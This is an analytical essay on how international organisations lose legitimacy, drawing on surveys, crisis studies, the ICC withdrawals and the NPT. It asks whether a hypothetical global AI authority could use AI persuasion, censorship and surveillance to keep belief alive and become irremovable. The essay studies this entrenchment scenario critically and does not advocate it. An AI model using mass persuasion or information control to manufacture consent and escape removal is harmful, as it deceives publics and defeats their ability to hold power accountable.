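# How international institutions lose legitimacy, and whether AI persuasion could stop it

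## What legitimacy means for an international body

International institutions are organisations that governments create by treaty to deal with shared problems. They include the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial trouble. Most have no army, police or power to tax, so they can act only while governments remain members, pay their contributions and carry out decisions, and while the public in those countries tolerates the arrangement. Legitimacy is an audience's belief that an institution has the right to rule and uses its authority properly.

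The subject bears on a dispute about AI. A global AI authority is a hypothetical international body that controls or licenses the most capable AI and can enforce its decisions on states. One worry about such a body is that nobody could remove it once it was in place. An answer to the worry is that it would lose support in time, as other institutions have. Spelled out, that answer has five premises:

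- **C1.** An international body can rule only while it has consent: governments are willing to stay in, fund and obey it, and publics are willing to accept it.
- **C2.** Over long periods consent rests mainly on legitimacy, because force and material advantage cannot hold it up alone.
- **C3.** Institutions lose legitimacy sooner or later, through unfairness, through failure, or because the generation that saw the need for them dies out.
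- **C4.** A body that has lost enough legitimacy loses consent, and with it the money, staff, powers and agreement it needs in order to rule.
- **C5.** A global AI authority would go the same way.

If all five hold, the authority could not be permanent. The reply is that advanced AI would give it a means of keeping belief alive which earlier institutions lacked:

- **A1.** Legitimacy is a belief, so anything that can change beliefs can in principle restore it.
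- **A2.** Advanced AI could persuade enough people, for long enough, to make up for the losses in C3, and could do so again with each new generation.
- **A3.** The authority could add information control (censorship, surveillance and selective disclosure) and good services, so that people would see fewer failures and have fewer grievances.
- **A4.** The authority would have better AI than its critics, and would use it for this purpose.

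Someone who gives this reply can accept C1, C2 and C4 but disputes C3 and C5, that is, whether an authority with these tools would suffer the usual loss of belief. A more radical critic would reject C1 and argue that an authority with advanced AI would not need consent at all.

Suppose that in each decade the authority, having survived so far, faces a chance *p* of a fatal loss of support. Its chance of lasting *n* decades is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the authority has about one chance in five of lasting three centuries and about one in thirteen of lasting five, and the odds keep falling towards zero. The defender of C3 therefore doesn't need rapid decay, only a risk that never drops below some fixed level above zero. For the authority to have any chance of lasting for ever, its AI would have to keep reducing the risk fast enough that the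 risks of all future decades add up to a finite sum, which is a demanding condition. The speed of decay still matters, because even if the authority is certain to fall eventually, people could live for three centuries under a body that nobody can remove.

No global AI authority exists, so every conclusion about one is an inference from other institutions, regimes that control information, and experiments on individuals.

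### Belief, right and consent

Legitimacy in the sense above is a fact about what people think. Philosophers also ask whether an institution has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes, and they call this normative legitimacy. A fair and competent body may have that right even if nobody respects it, and propaganda may win wide belief for a body that does not deserve it. The political scientist Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), keeps to the first sense. He writes that an outside observer cannot tell whether a rule is just from the fact that an actor accepts it as legitimate. The dispute over permanence also depends on belief, since belief might keep governments in and paying. Whether belief that an authority has manufactured can count as genuine consent is a separate, moral question.

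A government may also consent to stay in a body that it thinks has no right to rule, because leaving would do it too much harm. Consent can therefore last for a while after belief in the body's legitimacy has ended, and C2 is a claim about how long.

Attempts to raise belief in an institution's legitimacy are called legitimation, and attempts to lower it delegitimation. Legitimation claims are not evidence that anyone believes them. Many such claims accompanied China's launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Some appealed to the organization's purpose. In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, President Xi Jinping presents WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, and the founding agreement promises AI that serves all humanity.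 At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed to procedure, saying that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) reports that international organisations talk more about their purposes and performance than about their procedures, though procedure is gaining ground.

### Why governments obey

Hurd distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule, and each leaves a different kind of order behind it.

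Coercion works through fear of punishment. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq admitted UN weapons inspectors under sanctions and the threat of force, but obstructed them where it could. This fits Hurd's description of a coercive order, in which the enforcer spends heavily on surveillance and compliance drops when no one is watching.

States that follow rules out of self-interest do so because they calculate that they will benefit. A member of the World Trade Organization, for example, keeps its tariffs down because its trading partners then do the same, and may retaliate if it doesn't. An order based on self-interest can be stable while its members benefit, but they constantly recalculate and will leave once they find a better arrangement.

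An actor that sees a rule as legitimate has absorbed it into its own idea of what it wants, so it obeys out of habit and needs a special reason to disobey. Hurd's international example is sovereignty, in particular the norm that states do not intervene in each other's affairs. Governments largely take that norm for granted, and he finds this hard to explain if they follow it only out of fear or for gain.

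Most of the support for C2 comes from Hurd's argument about coercion. He argues that force breeds resentment, that each use of it makes people less likely to obey willingly the next time, and that social orders relying on it tend either to collapse or to become less coercive by making some of their practices legitimate. He generalises from political theory and the study of organisations rather than from a count of cases. His argument also depends on enforcement and surveillance being expensive, which cheap AI could change.

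Hurd observes that many relations of rule that people now accept began in coercion, perhaps including those of every modern liberal democracy. He adds that once people have internalized a belief in the legitimacy of that rule, the belief works differently from the force that produced it. A belief with an ugly origin is therefore not necessarily weak, which lends A1 some plausibility. But Hurd is describing processes that took generations, and an AI system that sends out messages is a different mechanism.

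Support for an institution also varies in depth. The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is approval of what an institution has lately done, from diffuse support, which is an attachment that outlasts bad results. A Kenyan who thinks well of the African Union because it has helped Kenya gives it specific support. An Italian who blames the European Union (EU) for years of austerity, but still thinks Italian courts should apply EU law, has withdrawn specific support and kept diffuse support. In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), written after Watergate, Easton wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents. He thought that change could be traumatic for a political system.

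If an institution loses only specific support during a bad decade, that does not establish C3, because the institution may win the approval back in a good one. Similarly, a message that persuades people to approve of last month's decision does not establish A2, because the authority would need people to stay attached to it even when they dislike its decisions.

### Whose belief counts

Hurd treats each state as a single actor that can feel obliged to follow a rule, and concedes that this assumption is contentious. In practice, an international body has several audiences with different powers over it. Governments vote in it, fund it and carry out its decisions. Elites hold leading positions in politics, the civil service, business, the media, research and civil society. They run much of global governance and shape what others hear about it. Publics elect or tolerate their governments. The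 body also depends on its own staff to keep doing the work.

These audiences may not judge by the same standards. Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Explaining Elite Perceptions of Legitimacy in Global Governance*, surveyed 728 elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, South Africa, the United States and global organisations. They asked about the IMF, the UN's climate convention and the UN Security Council. For all three, respondents who found the institution more democratic, effective and fair also found it more legitimate. Those who thought their country gained materially were also more favourable. Identifying with the world as a whole made no significant difference, although identity is important in studies of the general public. It is unclear whether seeing an institution as fair leads people to see it as legitimate, since those who already believe in the IMF may call it fair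 for that reason. The survey also grouped staff of global bodies with people from multinational companies, global media and international campaign groups, so little can be concluded about staff in particular.

A government and its public can view an international body differently, as the United States shows. Dellmuth and Tallberg find that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the UN rose from about 35 to about 45 per cent in the decade after 2010. Over the same years, the US government repeatedly criticised the liberal world order that the UN belongs to. An international body can therefore gain support among voters while losing it among the officials who decide on its budget. For a global AI authority, this implies that mass persuasion might not win over hostile governments. It also implies that an authority that had won over a few governments might survive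 public scepticism for a long time.

### How researchers measure it

Surveys are the most direct measure. Every few years, people in many countries rate their confidence in organisations for the World Values Survey, on a four-point scale from "a great deal" to "none at all". According to Dellmuth and Tallberg, it is the only cross-national source on the subject with global reach, but it has serious gaps. Until its latest wave (2017–2020), it covered few global bodies apart from the UN, and the countries included change between waves, which makes trends hard to follow.

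The regional surveys use different questions, so their results should not be used to rank the African Union, the EU and the South American trade bloc Mercosur. Respondents say how much the African Union does to help their country, which comes close to a pure test of specific support. For the EU, they say whether they tend to trust it, and for Mercosur, they give a score from 1 to 10. None of these questions is directly about whether the body has a right to rule, and people may hide what they think in countries where criticism is dangerous.

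Wording alone will not solve this. Easton discusses a study of the US Supreme Court that defined diffuse support as the belief that the court does its job impartially and competently. He points out that a rival classification would treat this belief as a kind of specific support. He also cites researchers who abandoned the distinction in practice because it depends on people's motives, which are hard to detect.

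A second approach is to count public challenges, such as protests and hostile statements in newspapers or on social media. Counts can cover years for which no survey exists, and they show when discontent becomes political. But they can also overstate discontent. News media exist partly to find problems, and Dellmuth and Tallberg find that elites talk about international organisations mostly in negative terms, even though on average they moderately support them. A high count may mean only that a body has become important enough to argue about, while a low one may reflect contentment, indifference or fear.

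Exits and arrears (unpaid contributions) are stronger evidence, because a government loses something by leaving or not paying. But they show only what governments do, and they come late. Between 2003 and 2017, trust in the EU ranged from 20 to 40 per cent in the United Kingdom, the lowest of the countries Dellmuth and Tallberg single out, but the country did not leave until January 2020. Arrears are also ambiguous, because a government may withhold money in protest or be short of it.

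Continued membership and compliance are even weaker evidence of legitimacy. Hurd stresses that members may comply with an institution out of fear, self-interest or belief in its legitimacy, so a high rate of compliance doesn't show which motive is at work. He suggests watching whether other centres of power help an institution when it is threatened, but grants that this test is also inconclusive. Evidence of lost legitimacy is strongest when several measures change together.

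### What a global AI authority would be, and what exists

A body that fitted the definition would need to know who is training or running the most capable systems, to permit or forbid that work, and to enforce a refusal against a state that wanted to go ahead. The nearest familiar model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but whose main recourse against a violator is to report it to the Security Council. A global AI authority would have to enforce its own rulings. The proposals now before governments ask for much less. At a summit in Barbados late in 2026, Guterres called on states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants it in place by 2027 with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI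 risks*. At the same summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that access to markets should depend on accepting a set of AI security principles. In Hurd's terms, this would secure compliance through self-interest, and it would need no new authority.

The international AI bodies of late 2026 advise states and bring them together. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue to build agreement among states (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to promote cooperation, safety and fair development.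 Neither that account nor Xinhua's mentions a power to inspect, license or punish.

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, and national governments make and enforce the law, though who may enforce what is still unsettled. The EU is a partial exception because its AI Act imposes binding duties, but only within its jurisdiction. In the clearest recent act of enforcement, a US government directive in June 2026 required the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

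## How often international bodies lose support, and what follows

If institutions lose legitimacy as they age, surveys repeated over decades should show the decline. The UN is the best case to check, because pollsters have asked about it for longer and in more countries than they have about any other global body.

### Confidence in the UN since the 1990s

Combining the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that about 58 per cent of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the UN in 1994, about 46 per cent in 2014 and about 48 per cent in 2020, when the series ends. Some of this movement could come from changes in which countries were surveyed, but the 17 countries that took part in all five waves of the World Values Survey between 1994 and 2019 show much the same fall, from 56 to 45 per cent. Steep drops in a few of them, such as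 Estonia (70 to 52) and Peru (52 to 34), pull the average down.

Dellmuth and Tallberg nevertheless conclude that citizens' support for international organisations has not persistently declined over the long run. In most countries they see fluctuation. American confidence in the UN dropped from about 55 to about 35 per cent between 1999 and 2009 and then partly recovered, while Japanese confidence stayed near 60 per cent. Support for regional bodies has not moved in a common direction either. Approval of the African Union moved between 50 and 60 per cent from 2002 to 2015, and approval of Mercosur rose from just under 50 to about 67 per cent over roughly the same years. Trust in the EU fell from 60 per cent in 2007 to about 38 per cent in 2013, after the financial crisis, and recovered to about 45 per cent by 2017.

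Their conclusion fits the regional bodies better than it fits the UN, which ended the period ten points below where it started. In *Do People Trust the UN?* (Global Observatory, 2023), Albert Trithart and Olivia Case of the International Peace Institute interpret the same surveys as showing that trust in the UN has declined slightly since the mid-1990s but stayed fairly steady over the last decade.

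The figures have dropped since. In a 2025 update that Vision of Humanity republished, Trithart and Felix Romier compare two annual surveys. The Pew Research Center found that the UN's average favourability fell from 65.2 per cent in spring 2021 to 59.7 per cent in spring 2024. Favourability fell in 12 of 14 countries, and most of the drop in the average came in the final year. The communications firm Edelman found that trust fell in 23 of 27 countries between autumn 2021 and autumn 2024, although the average levelled off in the final year.

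A loss of five or six points in three years is fast compared with the World Values Survey's ten or so in two decades, but it is not unprecedented. Edelman's trust figure had risen for several years before falling back to about its 2018 level, and Pew's was slightly lower than in 2013. In 2024, 58 per cent of Edelman's respondents still trusted the UN. The two surveys' results also differ for particular countries. In Spain, Pew found that favourability fell by more than ten points, while Edelman found that trust rose slightly. Both surveys were conducted before Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in January 2025, so they do not reflect any reaction to what his government did afterwards.

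All these averages leave out many of the people who deal with the UN most. The latest World Values Survey round covered about 90 countries and territories, but only three of the 46 least developed countries (Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Myanmar). None of the multi-country surveys covers a country that hosts one of the UN's large peacekeeping missions. The Global Observatory reports especially low confidence in places where the UN runs smaller operations, such as Cyprus and Lebanon. In a 36-country survey in 2020, around 40 per cent of respondents said they knew little or nothing about the UN. Much of the measured support therefore comes from people who have had no reason to question it. A global AI authority that inspected data centres and refused permissions would be harder to ignore, so steady opinion about the UN is a weak guide to how people would judge such an authority.

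The surveys rule out one version of C3, in which legitimacy declines steadily until none remains. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which support only fluctuates but could at some point fall low enough to be fatal. Trust in the EU, for example, fell 22 points in six years without any long-run trend. No survey shows how low support must fall before governments act on it.

### How often crises come

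A legitimacy crisis is a period when public challenges to an institution's right to rule peak. In *Global Legitimacy Crises* (2022), Sommerer, Agné and colleagues looked for such peaks in 32 organisations, half global and half regional, between 1985 and 2020. They searched international news agencies for reports of people accusing, blaming, criticising or protesting against an organisation, and found more than 6,000. A year counted as a crisis year if it had at least three such reports and fell in the top quarter of that organisation's years, either by the number of hostile reports or by their share of its total news coverage.

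On this measure, 22 of the 32 organisations had at least one crisis year, for a total of 109. The EU had 15 and NATO 12. Ten organisations were in crisis in 2001, none in 2014 or 2015, and seven in 2017. Sommerer and colleagues see no clear trend over the whole period. Hostile reports rose through the 1990s, peaked around the turn of the millennium and then fell, although news coverage of the organisations stayed high. Hostile reports rose again after 2016 but stayed below the earlier peak, and by 2019 and 2020 the total was near the average of the preceding decade. The WHO, however, had its worst year in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

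The method itself produces some of these results. Any organisation that is criticised regularly must have a worst quarter, so it will have crisis years even if nobody has stopped believing in it. An organisation without a crisis may just be obscure, like the Caribbean Community, which appeared in one hostile report in 36 years. So although a third of the sample had no crisis, this is poor evidence that a third of international bodies keep their legitimacy. The lack of a trend is better supported, because the raw number of hostile reports shows no trend either. However, the news agencies wrote in English and probably missed a lot of criticism from people living under authoritarian governments.

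The source of the criticism also matters. NATO's worst year was 1999, when its air campaign over Kosovo led to 573 hostile reports, many of them about critics outside the alliance. NATO does not depend on those critics for money or votes, so a body can have a severe crisis while its members' consent is intact. Since 2016 the pattern has been closer to what C4 describes. Governments made about half of all challenges between 1995 and 2004, and nearly three-quarters between 2015 and 2020. The recent increase came mainly from member governments, on whose consent these bodies depend.

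### What a crisis does to a body's power

According to C4, a body that loses enough legitimacy will lose its capacity to rule. Sommerer and colleagues divide that capacity into three parts: budget and staff, formal powers and the range of subjects a body may deal with, and the number of decisions it takes. They expected crises to damage all three, but their preliminary figures already seemed not to fit. The World Bank's budget grew almost in a straight line for 30 years, including during and after the mass protests of the late 1990s. Of four prominent bodies they plotted, only the WHO showed signs of stagnating after a crisis.

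They then tested whether large changes in capacity became statistically more likely in the one to four years after a crisis. Crises overall had no strong effect in either direction, but effects appeared when they separated crises by type of critic. When several kinds of critic attacked together, such as governments and campaigners, budgets, staff or decisions were more likely to fall in the short term. Cuts in resources were also more likely when street protest accompanied criticism from elites. But crises with a mixed set of critics also made growth in formal powers and decisions more likely two to four years later. Their explanation is that a crisis can draw attention to an organisation and prompt those who want it to succeed to repair or strengthen it.

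These findings have some limitations. The researchers tested many combinations of critic, capacity, direction of change and time lag, so a few significant results would appear by chance. They reduced this risk by highlighting results that held under two definitions of a large change. They did not adjust budgets for inflation, so they may have missed cuts in real terms. Their data on formal powers stop in 2010, so the study provides little evidence about what hostile member governments have done to international bodies recently. Sommerer and colleagues do not choose between the theory that crises weaken institutions and their own theory that crises can activate supporters.

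C4 still holds in a narrower form, because a body can face a burst of criticism without losing *enough* legitimacy, and none of the 32 bodies clearly reached the point at which most members stopped believing in it. But the study does undermine the inference that a body in crisis is weakening.

One of its two case studies shows how a body can survive a crisis by demanding less of its members. The UN climate convention's 2009 summit in Copenhagen failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, which had bound rich countries to cut emissions, and many governments and campaigners lost faith in the process. Six years later the same body produced the Paris Agreement, which covers both rich and poor countries but lets each government set its own target. Sommerer and colleagues count this as a gain in the convention's ability to reach decisions, since it answered complaints about fairness and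 secured a new global agreement, but they also describe it as a partial return of power to governments. A global AI authority might save itself in the same way, by turning binding limits into voluntary pledges. It would keep its name, staff and headquarters, but it could no longer enforce its decisions on states, so people would largely stop having reason to worry that nobody could remove it.

### Organisations that die and organisations that linger

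International organisations are less permanent than their reputation suggests. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist. In later work she found that young organisations and those with few members are the most likely to fold when there is a shock such as a war or an economic crisis. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra, in *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), found that organisations with large secretariats tend to live longer. A global AI authority with near-universal membership and a large technical staff would start with two of these advantages.

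However, an organisation's death is a poor measure of lost legitimacy, because organisations end for many reasons. Some finish their task, merge with others, or disappear in wars that have nothing to do with how people regard them. Others are replaced by a stronger successor. The World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1995 and took on new powers over intellectual property and services, and the African Union replaced the Organization of African Unity in 2001. A count of deaths may include both of the replaced bodies, even though governments had chosen to cooperate more closely in each case. Similarly, if an AI authority dissolved and handed its powers to a new body, the people living under it would have gained little.

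Counting only the organisations that die can also understate the loss of support, because an organisation can lose nearly all practical support and still exist on paper. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray uses "zombies" for organisations that hold meetings and keep some staff but make little progress towards their goals. She classed more than a third of the regional economic organisations she studied as zombies, far more than she classed as dead. Governments often find it easier to ignore a body than to abolish it. For C4, a zombie counts as a success because it has lost its capacity to rule.

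A withdrawal does not usually end an organisation either. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1984 and again in 2018, but UNESCO survived and the United States rejoined both times. Withdrawals are more dangerous when they remove a body's reason to exist. The Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance formed to contain the Soviet Union along its southern border, survived the loss of Iraq in 1959. But when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left in 1979, it had no regional members, and it dissolved that year. An authority over the most capable AI would similarly depend on a few states, because most of the relevant companies and computing power are in the United States and China. If either country left, the authority could have little to govern, however many other members remained. This is an inference from where the technology is, and it holds only if the authority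 cannot stop them from leaving.

### A government leaves while much of its public stays

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, including the climate convention. The US withdrawal from the WHO took effect later that month. The United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, with an assessed share of 22 per cent, and owes most of the UN's arrears. Arrears to the regular budget reached a record of about 1.57 billion dollars at the end of 2025. In late January, Guterres warned member states that the UN faced imminent financial collapse unless they paid in full or changed its financial rules.

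The American public had not demanded this. In a 2024 Pew survey reported by Vision of Humanity, 59 per cent of Americans said their country benefited from belonging to the WHO, and 39 per cent said it did not. In another survey that year, 60 per cent wanted the government to pay its peacekeeping dues on time and in full, while 23 per cent were opposed. Americans rated the UN itself less highly. According to Gallup, 33 per cent thought it was doing a good job in 2024, down from 45 per cent in 2021. But the figure was even lower in 2009, at 26 per cent, and the government was not leaving UN bodies in large numbers then.

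American support for the UN differs widely by party. In 2024, 71 per cent of Democrats had a favourable view of the UN but only 34 per cent of Republicans did, and the share of Republicans who thought the country benefited from UN membership had fallen from 49 to 42 per cent in two years. A government answers first to the voters who elected it, so low support among one party's voters can be enough to make a country leave an international body once that party wins. To keep such a country as a member, an AI authority would need support in every party that might plausibly govern it, which is harder than raising the national average.

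It is less clear that the organisations had lost legitimacy in the eyes of the US government. Trump's order described them as contrary to American interests, and a state that leaves because it expects to gain is acting on self-interest in Hurd's sense, whatever it thinks of a body's right to rule. The withdrawals are good evidence that consent is fragile when it depends on expected gain, but weaker evidence for C3, since these governments may never have held the belief in an institution's right to rule whose loss C3 describes. A later administration could also rejoin, as earlier ones rejoined UNESCO.

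Members of all these organisations could leave by giving notice, and a state that stopped paying risked little more than losing its vote. A global AI authority could, by definition, enforce its decisions on states, perhaps including a ban on leaving. The record of voluntary bodies may therefore overstate how easily such an authority would lose members, but its power to enforce decisions would also give states more reason to resist it.

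### What "indefinitely" requires

Death counts can suggest a rough scale for the risk. Sommerer and colleagues put the average age of existing organisations at 50 years. If that holds for the 343 survivors in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count, they have existed for about 17,000 years in total. If we guess that the 218 dead organisations lasted 25 years each, the total for both groups is about 22,600 organisation-years with 218 deaths, or roughly 1 per cent a year. This rate covers deaths from all causes and has the faults just described, so it shows only that the figure below is not absurd.

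As the earlier example showed, any constant risk pushes the chance of survival towards zero. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is 37 per cent after a century and about 0.004 per cent after a thousand years. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1 per cent but shrinks by 2 per cent of its value every year, perhaps because the authority's AI keeps getting better at holding support. All the future yearly risks then add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5. For small risks, the chance of surviving them all is close to *e* raised to minus that sum, or about 61 per cent. Most of the danger falls in the first century, so an authority that survived it would probably last.

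A yearly risk can also keep falling forever, but too slowly to leave any chance of lasting indefinitely. If the risk is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on, the yearly risks add up to infinity. The chance of lasting *n* years is then 99 ÷ (99 + *n*), which approaches zero as *n* grows.

| Yearly risk | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts for ever |
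|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1 in 100, then 1 in 101, 1 in 102 … | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, shrinks by 2% a year | 65% | 61% | 61% |

In the third row, the authority's yearly risk of losing consent for any reason must halve about every 34 years without end, and after five centuries it must be below one in two million. AI persuasion might reduce the part of that risk that comes from disbelief, but a war between members, a split among the authority's leaders or a rival with better AI could still end the authority. If persuasion and everything else the authority did cut the total risk to 0.1 per cent a year and no further, the authority would still fall eventually, but it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

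Data on existing organisations cannot show which of these patterns is right. Young bodies die more often than old ones, but this could be either because each organisation's risk falls with age or because each one's risk stays constant and the fragile ones die first. The record is also short. Sommerer and colleagues put the number of international organisations more than a century old at no more than 20. None of these has had advanced AI to defend itself with for long.

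This uncertainty weakens the claim that an authority would be sure to fall. Someone who gives the third row only a one in ten chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 1 per cent, should still put the chance of permanence at about 6 per cent. If the authority reached its thousandth year, that person should then be almost certain that its risk had been shrinking all along.

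## How unfairness and failure cost an institution its support

Under C3, unfairness and failure account for part of an authority's yearly risk of losing consent, but neither does damage on its own. An unfair rule can last for decades if the people it disadvantages do not know about it or have no better option. The authority loses support only once somebody notices the unfairness and describes it in terms that others accept. The complaint then has to reach an audience the authority depends on, and that audience has to withdraw something, such as approval, cooperation, money or membership.

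*Legitimation and Delegitimation in Global Governance* (Bexell, Jönsson and Uhlin, 2022) divides the middle of this process into practices (what critics and defenders do), justifications (the standards they appeal to) and audiences. In one example from 2020, President Trump moved to cut the WHO's funding and withdraw the United States, while the WHO tried to convince people around the world that it could respond effectively to COVID-19.

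Complaints also spread because people take cues from one another. *Peer Opinion and the Legitimacy of International Organizations* (Ecker-Ehrhardt, Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2024) reports three survey experiments in Brazil, Germany and the United States, in which people learned what others thought of the WHO, the IMF or the UN. In all three experiments, respondents moved towards the majority view, and in two, disapproval had a larger effect than approval. A loss of support could therefore lead to further losses. But the experiments measured people's views just after they read about others' opinions, so they do not show how far support would keep falling.

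### What people mean by unfair

Some complaints are about who gets a say. In 1926, when Germany was about to receive a permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, Brazil and Spain wanted one too. When neither got one, both gave notice that they would leave. Brazil left, though Spain later changed its mind. In 2010, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, similarly complained that the G20, a club of large economies, was self-appointed and its membership arbitrary (quoted in Dellmuth and Tallberg, *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, 2023).

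Giving major powers a special say in an international organization seems to reduce public support for it in other countries, according to a research review by Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), *Public opinion and international organizations*. The review also describes survey experiments by Arias and Hulvey in Brazil and France, in which Chinese leadership within the UN lowered the UN's legitimacy in both countries. American leadership had a weaker effect.

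A body may also give its members equal rights on paper but enforce its rules against only some of them. African governments' quarrel with the International Criminal Court (ICC) is mainly about this kind of uneven enforcement. Rules can also leave some members much better off than others even when they are applied exactly as written. The dispute over nuclear weapons is about a rule that was unequal from the start.

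### The African Union and the International Criminal Court

The ICC, in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when national courts are unable to act. It opened in 2002 with broad African support, and several of its first cases began when African governments asked it to investigate conflicts on their own territory. Relations worsened when it pursued national leaders. In 2009 it issued an arrest warrant for President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan over atrocities in Darfur. It later charged two Kenyan politicians, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, who were then elected president and deputy president in 2013.

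Critics of the International Criminal Court could point out that, until 2016, all its full investigations concerned African countries. The UN Security Council had referred Darfur to the court even though Sudan was not a member. Three of the Council's five permanent members (China, Russia and the United States) were not members either, yet they could help send other countries' leaders to the court and veto any referral of their own. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) attributes the court's low legitimacy among many African governments to the perception that it holds African leaders to a different standard. The court's defenders replied that the victims were African too, and that its loudest critics included the men it had charged.

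The court lost some of its capacity to rule before any member left, because governments withdrew their cooperation. In 2009 the African Union told its members not to help arrest Bashir, and several members of the court, including South Africa in 2015, let him visit and leave. The prosecutor dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014, complaining that Kenya's government had not fully cooperated, and the case against Ruto collapsed in 2016.

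In January 2017 an African Union summit adopted an "ICC Withdrawal Strategy" for leaving the International Criminal Court. It praised Burundi, South Africa and The Gambia, which had already given notice, as "pioneer implementers". According to the Institute for Security Studies' *The AU's (other) ICC strategy*, the idea went back to an intervention by Kenyatta, and the strategy did not bind any member. Human Rights Watch's *AU's 'ICC Withdrawal Strategy' Less than Meets the Eye* (2017) describes vocal opposition to it. *Gambia and South Africa to remain in the International Criminal Court*, from the human rights federation FIDH, names 14 African states that had reaffirmed their support for the court, including Nigeria, Senegal and Tunisia.

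In the end, only Burundi left. Journalists For Justice (2017) reported that South Africa revoked its notice after its High Court found the move unconstitutional, and that The Gambia did the same after a new government took office. Burundi's government had more to fear, because the court's prosecutor had begun examining killings and torture there in 2016. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies judged that the withdrawal campaign had gained little ground among the African public, and that portraying the court as a tool of neocolonialism had limited appeal.

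The complaint had more effect nine years later. The Coalition for the ICC's *AU Summit 2017* lists Burkina Faso and Mali among the states that wanted to stay and reform the court from inside. In June 2026 both gave formal notice of withdrawal, as did Niger. Soldiers had seized power in all three countries between 2020 and 2023, and their governments had denounced the court as "a tool of neocolonial repression", according to The Straits Times' *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court* (2026). A Human Rights Watch statement in allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) notes that none of the notices mentioned the growing condemnation of atrocities by the three countries' own security forces. Al Jazeera's *تحالف الساحل يغادر المحكمة الجنائية الدولية* reports that Mali's government had itself asked the court to investigate in 2012. The withdrawals take effect after a year, and a government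 can still revoke its notice, as Hungary's recently did. The court had 125 members in July 2026, according to Africanews' *Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger begin official withdrawal from ICC* (2026).

By then the charge of anti-African bias was weaker than it had been in 2016, because the court had issued warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024, and had taken the former Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, into custody in 2025. Three governments left anyway. Their predecessors had stayed when the evidence of bias was stronger, which suggests that the change of rulers mattered more than anything the court had done. The Philippines had also left, in 2019, a year after the prosecutor began examining killings in Duterte's war on drugs. Unfairness seldom seems to drive a government out by itself, but when a government already wants to leave, unfairness gives it an argument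 that others find credible, which makes leaving easier.

### The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, builds inequality into its definitions. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons and accepts international inspections. In return, all members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

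India's government called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and never joined. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and all three countries acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb three years later. No other member announced its withdrawal in the treaty's first 55 years. Several states that had stayed out later joined, including South Africa, which dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, and Brazil, which joined in 1998 after decades of criticizing the treaty as unjust.

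Most members without weapons had practical reasons to stay. They had no plans to build a bomb but a strong interest in stopping their neighbours from building one. Some relied on an American promise to defend them, and membership made it easier to buy reactors and fuel. In Hurd's terms, much of this is self-interest. In 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, its members had to extend it either for a fixed period or indefinitely. They chose to extend it indefinitely, without a vote, in exchange for new pledges on disarmament. The disadvantaged states helped make an unequal arrangement permanent and gave up a regular chance to bargain over it.

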